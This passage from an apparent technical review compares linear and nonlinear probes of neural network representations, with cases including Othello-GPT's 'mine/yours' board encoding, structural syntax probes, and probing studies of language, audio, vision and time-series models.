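In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, when data were very scarce, the probe overfitted to BERT's vectors and predicted less well than label frequencies alone. They present their results as learning curves, which is close to Voita and Titov's approach, since adding up a learner's log loss on each label along such a curve gives the length of an online code.

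### What 52.0% underestimates

These measures give different verdicts on Discourse Coherence, where logistic regression scored 52.0% and the MLP 61.0% on the same vectors. Chen and colleagues report accuracies, not cross-entropies, but an accuracy also sets a minimum for the mutual information. If half the passages are coherent, an accuracy of a requires at least

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

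bits per passage. That is about 0.001 bits for 52.0% and 0.035 for 61.0%. The nine-point gain raises the minimum about thirtyfold, although both amounts are tiny compared with the 1 bit needed to answer every item.

The scores of 52.0% and 61.0% therefore greatly underestimate mutual information. The fully trained ALBERT model scored 96.8% on the Wikipedia passages, so their text must contain at least 0.80 bits per passage about the answer. If the frozen baseline encoder gives every sentence a different vector, its six vectors contain the same amount of information about the answer as the text. But this would also be true of an untrained network that gives every sentence a different vector, so the underestimate is not evidence that the baseline learned anything about discourse.

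The 52.0% figure may be about right as an estimate of linearly usable information, since the class means are nearly equal. It clearly underestimates what a larger family of classifiers can use, and it might also be slightly too low for linear classifiers because the training set is small.

Codelength might not favour the MLP. Even a probe that was right 61% of the time from the first passage to the last, with well-calibrated probabilities, would save only 3.5% of the bits. DiscoEval's hidden layer is so large that an MLP trained on the first few hundred passages would probably be confidently wrong about many of the next ones, and could easily need more bits than guessing. A linear classifier with element-wise products might have a shorter code. Running online coding on both would be a good test of Chen and colleagues' decision to add a hidden layer instead of products.

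On a Pareto plot, the two scores would be two points on the same encoder's curve. Measuring complexity by memorisation has an advantage here over Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because it uses training accuracy and so doesn't require passages to recur in the test set. But since both classifiers can memorise the whole training set, researchers would have to vary the penalty on the weights or the number of hidden units to get a useful curve.

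None of these calculations isolates what the encoder's training added. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this by comparing two probes, one trained on a baseline representation with zeros in place of the encoder's vectors, and the other trained on the baseline and the encoder's vectors together. The second probe's improvement over the first is the usable information that the encoder adds. For Discourse Coherence, the baseline could be averaged GloVe vectors, with an MLP as the probe in both cases. This is better than training separate probes on GloVe and the encoder and subtracting their scores, because an encoder could score no higher than GloVe and still provide information that GloVe lacks.

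### Features that are stored linearly but hard to read linearly

A linear probe can also fail when a vector holds too many features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions a vector needs for every feature to be recoverable. In their model, each of m possible features has its own direction, and the vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. At most k features are active at a time.

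A classical result on recovering sparse signals shows that a nonlinear decoder can recover k active features out of m from a vector with on the order of k log(m/k) numbers. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) numbers, and that on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the vector length needed for nonlinear decoding and nearly quadruples it for linear decoding. With either kind of decoder, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the vector's length.

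The difference comes from interference. A linear probe for one feature also responds slightly to the other active features, and as many as k of these responses can add together. To keep the total error below ε, each response has to be smaller than about ε/k. In the standard construction, fitting in enough directions with so little overlap requires a number of dimensions proportional to k²/ε². A nonlinear decoder can instead search for the smallest combination of features that explains the whole vector.

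Adding a constant and a function such as the ReLU to the linear probe's output doesn't reduce the required length by much, because a function that never decreases cannot separate cases that the weighted sum failed to separate. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could do. The theorem shows that a linear probe can miss a feature that the encoder stores in the simplest possible way. It doesn't show that an MLP trained on a few thousand examples would recover the same feature, because the nonlinear decoder in the classical result solves an optimisation problem using the known feature directions.

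Surveys from 2026 treat these as separate questions. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can recover it, and how much data or decoder complexity recovery takes. They also separate how a representation forms from how the model uses it. A linear probe can show that a feature has become linearly decodable, but to learn whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output.

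*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends caution when a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, and warns that a highly nonlinear probe may appear to construct a property from noise when the test set is small. This caution is sensible for a probe on a single vector, but when a probe must compare separately encoded sentences, the linear probe's failure follows from the algebra and isn't by itself a reason to distrust the MLP.

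Some researchers now check linear probe results with the other methods. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used linear probes to test whether a language model's internal states reveal what type of opponent it faces in a repeated game. The probes did worse as the inference required more reasoning steps. The information might still have been present in a nonlinear form, so the researchers repeated the test with a probe that had two hidden layers. Its performance fell in the same way, again most sharply between one step and two. They concluded that the restriction to linear probes did not fully explain the decline. They also ran a description-length probe on the same question.

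## The Othello model: a nonlinear probe succeeds, then a linear one with new labels

When an MLP probe succeeds where a linear probe fails, researchers rarely learn what the MLP did differently. They did learn this for a small network trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

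### Probing for the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next square played from a list of the previous ones. It was not given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

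Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal vectors, of 512 numbers each, encoded the position on the board. Each probe classified each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. At the best layer, a linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time and an MLP with one hidden layer 1.7%. On the untrained model, their best error rates were 26.7% and 25.4%. The hidden layer helped much more on the trained model than on the untrained one, where it made little difference, which is good evidence that the MLP was not computing the board from the moves by itself.

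To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took a partial game and adjusted the model's vectors by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square. The model then completed its prediction from the adjusted vectors. If it used the board, its predicted moves should have been legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

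Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the colour labels, their linear probe reached 75.0% and their MLP 98.7%.

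Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The product mt then gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white.

| Player to move (t) | Owner (m) | Colour (mt) |
|---|---|---|
| black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

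This is an exclusive-or, because the disc is white when exactly one of the statements "the disc is mine" and "black is to move" is true. Suppose the model's vector encodes the first statement as m along one direction and the second as t along another. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of m and t, but the color depends on their product, which it cannot compute, just as it could not compare the two topics in the earlier example. With the "mine" labels, the probe only has to read m.

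The error rates fit this account. Always answering "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time, so about 47% of squares are empty. (A footnote by Li and colleagues gives 47% as the error, but that must be the accuracy, because a 60-move game averages about 30 empty squares out of 64.) A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong 26.5% of the time. On the colour labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe was wrong 25.0% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, which suggests that it also found some weak clues to colour.

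*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's informal account of the discovery, gives more direct evidence. Nanda trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. When the player to move is fixed, colour and ownership are the same up to a sign, and both probes were nearly perfect on the colour labels. Their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. A single probe for all positions has to use one set of weights for both cases, so the two patterns cancel out.

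Nanda speculates that the MLP probe extracted m and t separately and combined them itself. Neither study tested this directly, but two hidden units per square would be enough.

The new labels also made it easier to change the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's vectors, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no change. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

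Other researchers have found the same linear pattern. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with ownership labels works even on a one-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used a different method in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

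### Which probe was right?

The MLP probe showed that the model's vectors encoded the board state. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that training had taught the model little about the position, because the linear probe's error was only about six points lower than on an untrained model. But the MLP's success did not show how the vectors encoded the board, and the conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear depended on the choice of labels.

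The first set of interventions could not settle this either. Gradient descent through the MLP changed the model's predictions almost as well as adding a vector did, so a successful intervention shows that the model uses the information but not that the information is stored in the form the probe assumes. The model also may not always use the full board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, it often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

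Ownership is a natural label because the rules treat the two colours alike. To find the legal moves, a player needs to know which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", but not which are black. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give the example of gravity, which depends on the square of a distance. If a model of physics stored the squared distance in one neuron, a researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

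Redefining the property also carries a risk, because a researcher can keep trying labels until a linear probe works. The ownership labels are convincing because they are simple, they follow from the rules, and their directions predict the effect of editing the vectors. New labels will not make every nonlinear result linear. Lee and colleagues list features for which researchers have found other shapes, such as numbers arranged along a spiral in several language models and token positions stored in concentric layers in a recurrent network.

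### Why relabelling doesn't help with coherence

The Othello case has the same algebra as the two-topic example, since the answer in each is a product of two quantities.

The new labels work in Othello because the game record shows whose turn it is. Multiplying the colour by t gives ownership, and anyone who knows the turn can convert ownership back to colour. In the two-topic example, the same method would multiply the coherence label ab by the first sentence's topic, a, leaving b, the second sentence's topic. A linear probe can predict b perfectly, but this no longer tests for coherence, because the new labels remove the first topic, which the probe was supposed to compare with the second.

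The two cases also support different conclusions about the encoder. In Othello, a single vector summarises the whole game. The model had already computed who owned each disc, which takes substantial computation because one move can flip discs far away, and the probe only had to combine that result with whose turn it was. In Discourse Coherence, the encoder never processed the sentences together, so the classifier has to make the whole comparison.

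### A quadratic probe for syntax

If some questions require a nonlinear probe, researchers still have to choose one, and a hidden layer is not the only option. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, chose a form that matched a specific hypothesis about geometry. In a sentence's grammatical tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The keepers carried the oil", "keepers" is one link from "carried", and the two articles are four links apart. The probe learns a matrix B that makes

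d² = |B(h_i − h_j)|²

as close as possible to this distance for every pair of words, where h_i and h_j are the words' vectors. To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the links with the smallest total distance.

Researchers often call this probe linear because B is a linear map, but its output is quadratic. With A = BᵀB, it expands to

d² = h_iᵀA h_i + h_jᵀA h_j − 2h_iᵀA h_j

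The last term is bilinear, so this well-known "linear" probe has the interaction that a linear classifier on concatenated vectors lacks.

The probe recovered 82.5% of the tree's links from BERT-Large and 77.0% from ELMo. An untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 59.8%, and linking each word to the next scored 48.9%. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly recover trees more accurately. They wanted to test the stricter claim that one distance measure encodes the whole tree, and a flexible probe could succeed even if that claim were false.

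White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a different distance would work better. They used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if some nonlinear transformation had first been applied to them. This gives a nonlinear probe with exactly as many parameters as the original. Their best kernel, the radial basis function or RBF, gives

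d² = 2 − 2 exp(−|B(h_i − h_j)|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The table shows the percentage of links recovered from a multilingual BERT.

| Language | Original probe | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
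| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They point out that the RBF resembles the formula BERT uses to compute attention weights between words. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found the RBF more effective than the linear probe on BERT.

The RBF's gains are real, but they do not establish that conclusion. For any given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the original distance does, so both put the word pairs in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, so the original probe would find the same tree as the RBF probe if it had the same B. The RBF must therefore have helped training find a better B.

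A likely reason is that the RBF distance cannot exceed √2, while distances in the tree start at 1 and can be much larger. The probe cannot fit the long distances, so training concentrates on separating neighbouring words from the rest, which is what the score for recovered links depends on. White and colleagues similarly explain why the RBF did less well at ranking all the distances, where it beat the original probe in only three of the six languages.

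### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a general rule for choosing a nonlinear probe. A model's final layer usually applies a linear map to its last internal vector to produce output scores. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models always produce the same scores this way, and their vectors and output weights use all the available dimensions, one model's vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the final layer also adds constants, the vectors may also differ by a shift. The individual entries of a vector therefore depend partly on chance during training.

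They therefore require that a family of probes can compute the same scores after any such change of coordinates. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite set. Their main theorem is that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds every product of two entries.

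Element-wise products depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating two-dimensional vectors x and y by 45 degrees turns the product x₁y₁ into ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), up to signs, which includes products of different entries, such as x₁y₂. DiscoEval's product features can therefore work well for one encoder and badly for another that contains the same information in rotated form.

The theorem is a weaker argument against MLPs. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units can absorb any change of coordinates into its first layer, so it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because the sum of two such networks may need more hidden units. Researchers who use another measure of simplicity, such as codelength, have no reason to exclude MLPs.

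In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor hid two values, each +1 or −1, in vectors of 64 numbers and tested whether probes could tell if the two values were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1%, and a quadratic probe scored 100%.

Their test on real language is closer to the sentence-comparison problem. They took the vector of a subject from one sentence and the vector of a verb from another, and tested whether probes could tell if the two agreed in number, as "keepers" and "carry" do. The vectors came from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. Some probes received the vectors themselves, while others received 60 scores from linear probes that Lee and Kondor had already trained to detect grammatical properties of single words. The table gives the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a mismatched one, where 0.5 is guessing.

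| Probe | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, linear | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Vectors, with element-wise products | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |
| Scores, linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Scores, all products of two | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Scores, one product of two weighted sums | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The probe in the last row multiplies one weighted sum of the scores by another and adds a linear part. It beat the linear probe on the same scores by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the probe with all 1,830 products, which fitted its 4,000 training pairs almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. It mattered that the probe had both the right kind of interaction and few enough weights to learn it.

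Element-wise products of the raw vectors helped by only 2.6 to 8.7 points, so adding such products to Discourse Coherence, as suggested earlier, may help little. The comparison with the last row is not quite fair, though, because the 60 scores came from probes trained on extra grammatical labels, including labels for number, which the probes on raw vectors did not have. Lee and Kondor's agreement results include no MLP, so they do not show whether a product beats a hidden layer. Their argument about coordinates applies strictly only to a model's final layer, as they acknowledge.

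A similar probe for Discourse Coherence could multiply two weighted sums for each of the 15 pairs of sentences. With the baseline encoder's vectors of 2,400 numbers, the products would need 72,000 weights and the linear part 14,400. The total of 86,400 is about 1/333 of the number in DiscoEval's hidden layer. If the raw vectors were again too hard to learn from, researchers could first train topic probes, using Wikipedia's categories as labels.

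## Language, audio and vision models probed with both classifiers

Researchers who probe recent models mostly report linear results, and some also train an MLP on the same vectors to check whether the linear scores were too low. In one 2025 study of language models, the MLP's accuracy ranged from 29 points above the linear probe's to 62 points below, so the MLP result can be less reliable than the linear one.

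### A gap between two selectivities

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models across six languages for the inflection of a word in a sentence (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share). They trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units, using both the real labels and a random label for each word form.

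Their linear separability gap is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. Writing out both selectivities and regrouping the terms gives

gap = (MLP − linear on real labels) − (MLP − linear on random labels)

The gap is therefore negative when the hidden layer helps more with random labels than with real ones, even if it helps a lot with both. The table gives accuracies and differences in percentage points. Goldfish is a family of small models, each trained on one language. The other rows are for English.

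| Model and layer | Property | Linear | MLP | Gain, real labels | Gain, random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, middle | inflection | 97.7 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 14.6 | −14.0 |
| BERT-Base, middle | lexeme | 66.5 | 80.8 | 14.3 | 20.8 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle | inflection | 95.9 | 95.6 | −0.3 | −6.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle | lexeme | 61.0 | 90.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 | −2.1 |
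| GPT-2-Small, last | lexeme | 53.0 | 7.5 | −45.5 | −39.5 | −6.0 |
| Goldfish Turkish, a quarter of the way up | lexeme | 97.3 | 53.6 | −43.7 | −61.4 | 17.7 |

In every language except Turkish, the gap was mostly negative or near zero. Li and Subramani conclude that higher-capacity probes tend to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. That is reasonable for inflection, where there is almost no room to improve on the linear probe.

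The conclusion is doubtful for lexemes because the control task is nearly the same as the real one. In both, the probe has to identify a word and recall its label, and the real labels are easier only because forms of one lexeme share a label. The Chinese data have 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so almost every form is its own lexeme. The linear probe's selectivity on these data is about zero at every depth, although its accuracy ranges from 67% to 98%. BERT-Base's 14-point gain on English lexemes may therefore reflect real information that the linear probe missed, despite the negative gap.

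A positive gap is evidence of nonlinearly encoded information only if the MLP also scores higher than the linear probe on the real task. The Turkish results do not appear to meet this condition, though Li and Subramani describe them as a notable exception in which a positive gap shows that an MLP can extract additional signal. On the Goldfish model, the MLP got far fewer Turkish lexemes right than the linear probe did, and the gap is positive only because the MLP fell even further behind on the random labels. Turkish was also the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words. Similarly, for English inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap is positive at all five reported depths, but the MLP never beats the linear probe on the real labels.

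The MLP's size also affects the comparison, because it has to distinguish thousands of lexemes with only 64 hidden units. The 2018 word content task had a similar bottleneck. At the last layer, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe on lexemes for 13 of the 20 models in the English results.

The second choice favours the MLP. The linear probe is a ridge regression, which uses squared error to fit targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When three classes lie along a line, this method can fail to ever choose the middle one, although a linear classifier with a softmax can separate all three. The MLP used a softmax, so some of its 29-point gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B may come from the loss function rather than the hidden layer.

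### When the MLP does no better

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four audio models encode how a person speaks. The recordings had four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles, such as whispered, laughing and sad. They averaged each layer's vectors over time, trained logistic regression to identify the style from three speakers, and tested it on the fourth. The probes' accuracy peaked at 82% to 85%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When asked to describe the tone, the three models that can hold a conversation named the style correctly only 20% to 54% of the time.

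To check whether the linear probes had missed anything, Koduru and colleagues trained an MLP with 256 hidden units at 19 layers.

| Model | Layers tested | Linear accuracy | MLP minus linear, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 4 | 50.0 to 83.5 | −2.1 to 0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 5 | 78.5 to 82.0 | −1.8 to −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5 | 73.6 to 85.3 | −1.4 to 0.4 |
| Chroma-4B | 5 | 57.2 to 85.3 | −4.1 to −0.2 |

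The MLP scored 1.0 points lower than the linear probe on average, and lower at 15 of the 19 layers. Koduru and colleagues infer that the linear probe's scores are close to the best that either linear or nonlinear decoding could achieve.

Their own Whisper results contradict this. At the first layer, the linear probe scored 50.0% and the MLP 47.9%, but at layer 24 the linear probe scored 83.5%. Whisper's encoder computes every later layer from the first one, so the first layer's vectors must already contain the style information that the linear probe detected at layer 24, even though neither probe detected it at the first layer. Averaging over time may have removed some of it, and the rest may have needed more computation than the MLP could learn from three voices.

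When the MLP scores lower than the linear probe, that is also a sign that it fell short of what it could do, because its 256 hidden units were enough to match the linear probe at every layer. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, 14 ReLU units can reproduce logistic regression's seven scores exactly.

Early stopping may be part of the reason. Koduru and colleagues used scikit-learn, which by default holds out a random tenth of the training data and stops training when accuracy on that tenth no longer improves. The held-out clips come from the same three speakers as the rest of the training data, so accuracy on them can't show that the MLP is learning habits the fourth speaker doesn't share.

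This doesn't undermine the main finding that the models encode more about speaking style than they express. A linear probe's score of 82% is enough to establish that, even if a better probe would score higher.

An MLP can also fail badly on one dataset after working well on others. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses probes to detect hallucinations, which are false statements by a language model, from the model's internal vectors. It tests three models in English, Hindi and Hinglish (a mixture of the two), with vectors from the prompt and from the answer. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. In 16 of the 18 conditions, the MLP was within 0.03 of the linear probe. With Mistral's prompt vectors, the MLP scored 0.890 in Hindi and 0.699 in Hinglish, while the linear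 probe scored 0.947 and 0.893. Someone who had run only the MLP might have concluded that mixing languages removed much of the information about hallucinations from the vectors.

Researchers can test whether an MLP can find nonlinear information in their data. They could take two yes-or-no properties that a linear probe reads well from the vectors, label each item by whether the two properties agree, and train the MLP on these labels with the same amount of data and the same settings as in the original task. If the MLP can't learn this simple interaction, its failure to beat the linear probe on the original task is little evidence that the vectors lack nonlinear information about that task. If it can, the failure is stronger evidence, though the information may still be in a form harder to decode than a product of two properties.

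### Where the MLP finds more

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* includes a case where the choice of probe mattered at one layer of a model but not at another. The model is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and the probes use only its text encoder. Each caption describes up to five relationships between objects. A probe learns to name one of them, choosing among 16 spatial relations such as "on" and "behind". The researchers then change the word for that relation, for instance from "on" to "beneath", and run the probe on the edited caption. Its score is

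share of edited captions where the probe names the new relation − 1/16

Guessing scores zero and a perfect probe scores 0.938. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same test on word counts, which record which words a caption contains but not their order. The MLP had two hidden layers with 256 and 128 units.

| Input to the probe | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
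| CLIP, layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

With 242 test captions, these scores mean the MLP raised the number of correct answers from 26 to 67 at layer 2, but only from 31 to 36 at the last layer. The last-layer gain is well within sampling error.

The paper notes that the MLP doesn't reach the linear word-count score of 0.359 at any layer, and argues that the last layer has lost the relation instead of encoding it nonlinearly. But this compares an MLP's score with a linear baseline. Layer 2 keeps 13% of the word-count signal when both scores come from linear probes and 98% when both come from MLPs. At the last layer, the figures are 18% and 39%. These figures still suggest that CLIP's final sentence vector loses much of the relation, but the linear probe alone would have greatly underestimated how much of it layer 2 keeps.

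The MLP's last-layer score is also not an upper bound on what a classifier could recover from that layer. The MLP had 1,196 training captions and set aside a fifth of them for early stopping, which left about 60 per relation. On word counts it scored 0.141 lower than logistic regression, so it missed information that the counts contained.

Taking the vector from a different place in the caption made much more difference than changing the classifier. A linear probe on vectors from the relation word averaged 0.930 at the last layer, close to the maximum. CLIP therefore still encodes which relation word the caption contains, but little of this information reaches the vector that summarises the caption.

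The MLP also found information earlier than the linear probe in PatchTST, a model that forecasts time series. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares a linear probe with an MLP of 128 hidden units. For properties such as volatility, the MLP reached its highest accuracy on the model's input embeddings, while the linear probe improved only after a later processing step. This is probably because volatility depends on squared changes, which an MLP can approximate from the raw values. The paper still treats linear probes as the better choice because PatchTST makes its forecasts with a linear output layer, so a linear probe measures what that layer can use.

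*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looks for the answers to simple tasks in language models' internal vectors, across 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier vector, found the answer in 61 combinations. The tuned lens, which first applies a trained linear correction, found one more. An MLP found another five, and no method found the last five. In one of the MLP's successes, the right answer was among its top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for either lens and 34.6% for the MLP on a control task. In six cases, the MLP did well on both the real task and the control, so the researchers did not count them.

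These five successes don't prove that the information was nonlinear, because the researchers trained the MLP, but not the two lenses, on the answers. A linear probe trained on the same answers might also have found them. The "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has the same problem. It is a trained MLP's accuracy minus what is linearly readable through the model's output layer, and unlike Li and Subramani's gap, it doesn't correct for random labels.

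### Conclusions that hold with either probe

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and seeing an object after each turn, and asked them to predict what the person would see after the last turn. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn, which the text states, with over 99% accuracy in most layers. They did much worse on the person's orientation in the room, which depends on all the turns so far. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, accuracy on orientation rose over the first 20 layers and then fell. The text-only LLaMA2-7B scored lower.

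In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that MLPs scored higher than linear probes on both models, but the ranking of the models and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same. They therefore used linear probes for the main experiments. This is a good reason to trust their conclusions about rankings and trends, which can hold even when every score is too low. But they also conclude that the models struggle to encode orientation accurately at any layer. That conclusion depends on how much the MLPs improved the scores, which they don't report.

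A higher MLP score would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a person makes two turns, each of 0 or 180 degrees. They end up facing backwards when exactly one turn is 180 degrees, which is an exclusive-or, as in the Othello case. If the model stores the two turns separately, an MLP can compute the orientation from them and a linear probe can't, so the MLP's success would not show that the model had computed the orientation.

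### Properties and relations

The hidden layer helped much more on Discourse Coherence than on the 2018 single-sentence tests, but the newer studies don't show that MLPs help more with relations.

| Label | What determines it | MLP minus linear, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, English, middle layers | one word | −1.6 to 1.1 |
| Lexeme, English, middle layers | one word | −4.2 to 29.1 |
| Speaking style, 19 layers | one recording | −4.1 to 0.4 |
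| Spatial relation, eight CLIP layers | one word that names a relation | −0.4 to 16.9 |
| Orientation in a room | all the turns so far | higher, no figures |

The largest gain is for lexemes, which are a property of a single word. A probe can identify the relation from the word for it, without comparing the two objects, which is why word counts do so well. CLIP's result at layer 2 is therefore not clear evidence for relations, even though the MLP's gain on colour words at the same layer was only 6.0 points.

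*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* also has a test that does depend on how the objects relate. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell original captions, such as "cat on mat", from versions with the subject and object swapped, such as "mat on cat". It scored 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. They report no MLP score for this test, which would have been the most useful comparison.

More importantly, unlike in Discourse Coherence, all these probes receive vectors from a model that has read or heard the whole input, so there is no algebraic reason for a linear probe to fail. These studies also can't isolate the effect of the label, because there are too few of them and they differ in training data, probes and models all at once. A fair test would encode the same pairs of words or sentences separately and then together, and run both classifiers each time.

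### Recent probes with product terms

Some recent studies of pairs use a bilinear probe, which multiplies the entries of one vector by those of the other. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study six relations between nouns, including category and member, whole and part, and opposites. The probe learns a separate weight matrix for each relation. The two nouns come from different sentences, so the model has not processed them together.

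Cao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies failed to find a general pattern for category words partly because their probes used concatenated vectors. One of those studies, from 2020, used an MLP with one hidden layer. Cao and colleagues report that its accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was new, but below 60% when both words were. The hidden layer allowed the words to interact, so an additive score can't explain the failure. The MLP may not have learned a comparison that worked for new words, as happened with Vu and Shwartz's MLP on BLESS.

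With the bilinear form, researchers can also test whether the order of the two words matters, since swapping them has the same effect as transposing the weight matrix. After a swap, the prediction should stay the same for a symmetric relation such as synonymy, but should change from category–member to member–category for a pair with that relation. Cao and colleagues found that directional relations were easier to tell apart than symmetric ones. They also found that the models' vectors encoded the logical properties of directional relations better, though only moderately well.

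With vectors of 1,000 numbers, a bilinear probe would need a million weights for each relation, and the dataset has only 137 distinct pairs of opposites. Cao and colleagues therefore kept all forms of every test word out of the training set. They also subtracted the score of the same probe trained on random vectors. Because the test words are new, this control can learn only how common each relation is. Subtracting its score corrects for chance, but it doesn't measure how much of the comparison the original probe learned from its labels.

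*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) examines why models that learn "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". It tests three ways of relating two entities' vectors: a linear map from one to the other, a fixed shift between them, and a bilinear score. In a model that could make the reverse inference, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports 81.1% accuracy for a bilinear probe that detects whether two entities stand in a given relation. That result alone shows that multiplying the two vectors' components is enough to reach this accuracy, but not that it is necessary.

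The word "bilinear" can also describe a probe that is still linear in the model's vector. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies such a probe to the Othello model. The probe learns one set of numbers for each square and another for each state a square can be in, then multiplies the two sets to produce the weights it applies to the model's vector. It matched the ordinary linear probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. It needs fewer parameters because the squares share structure. Since it never multiplies one entry of the model's vector by another, it could not have recovered disc colour from ownership and whose turn it was.
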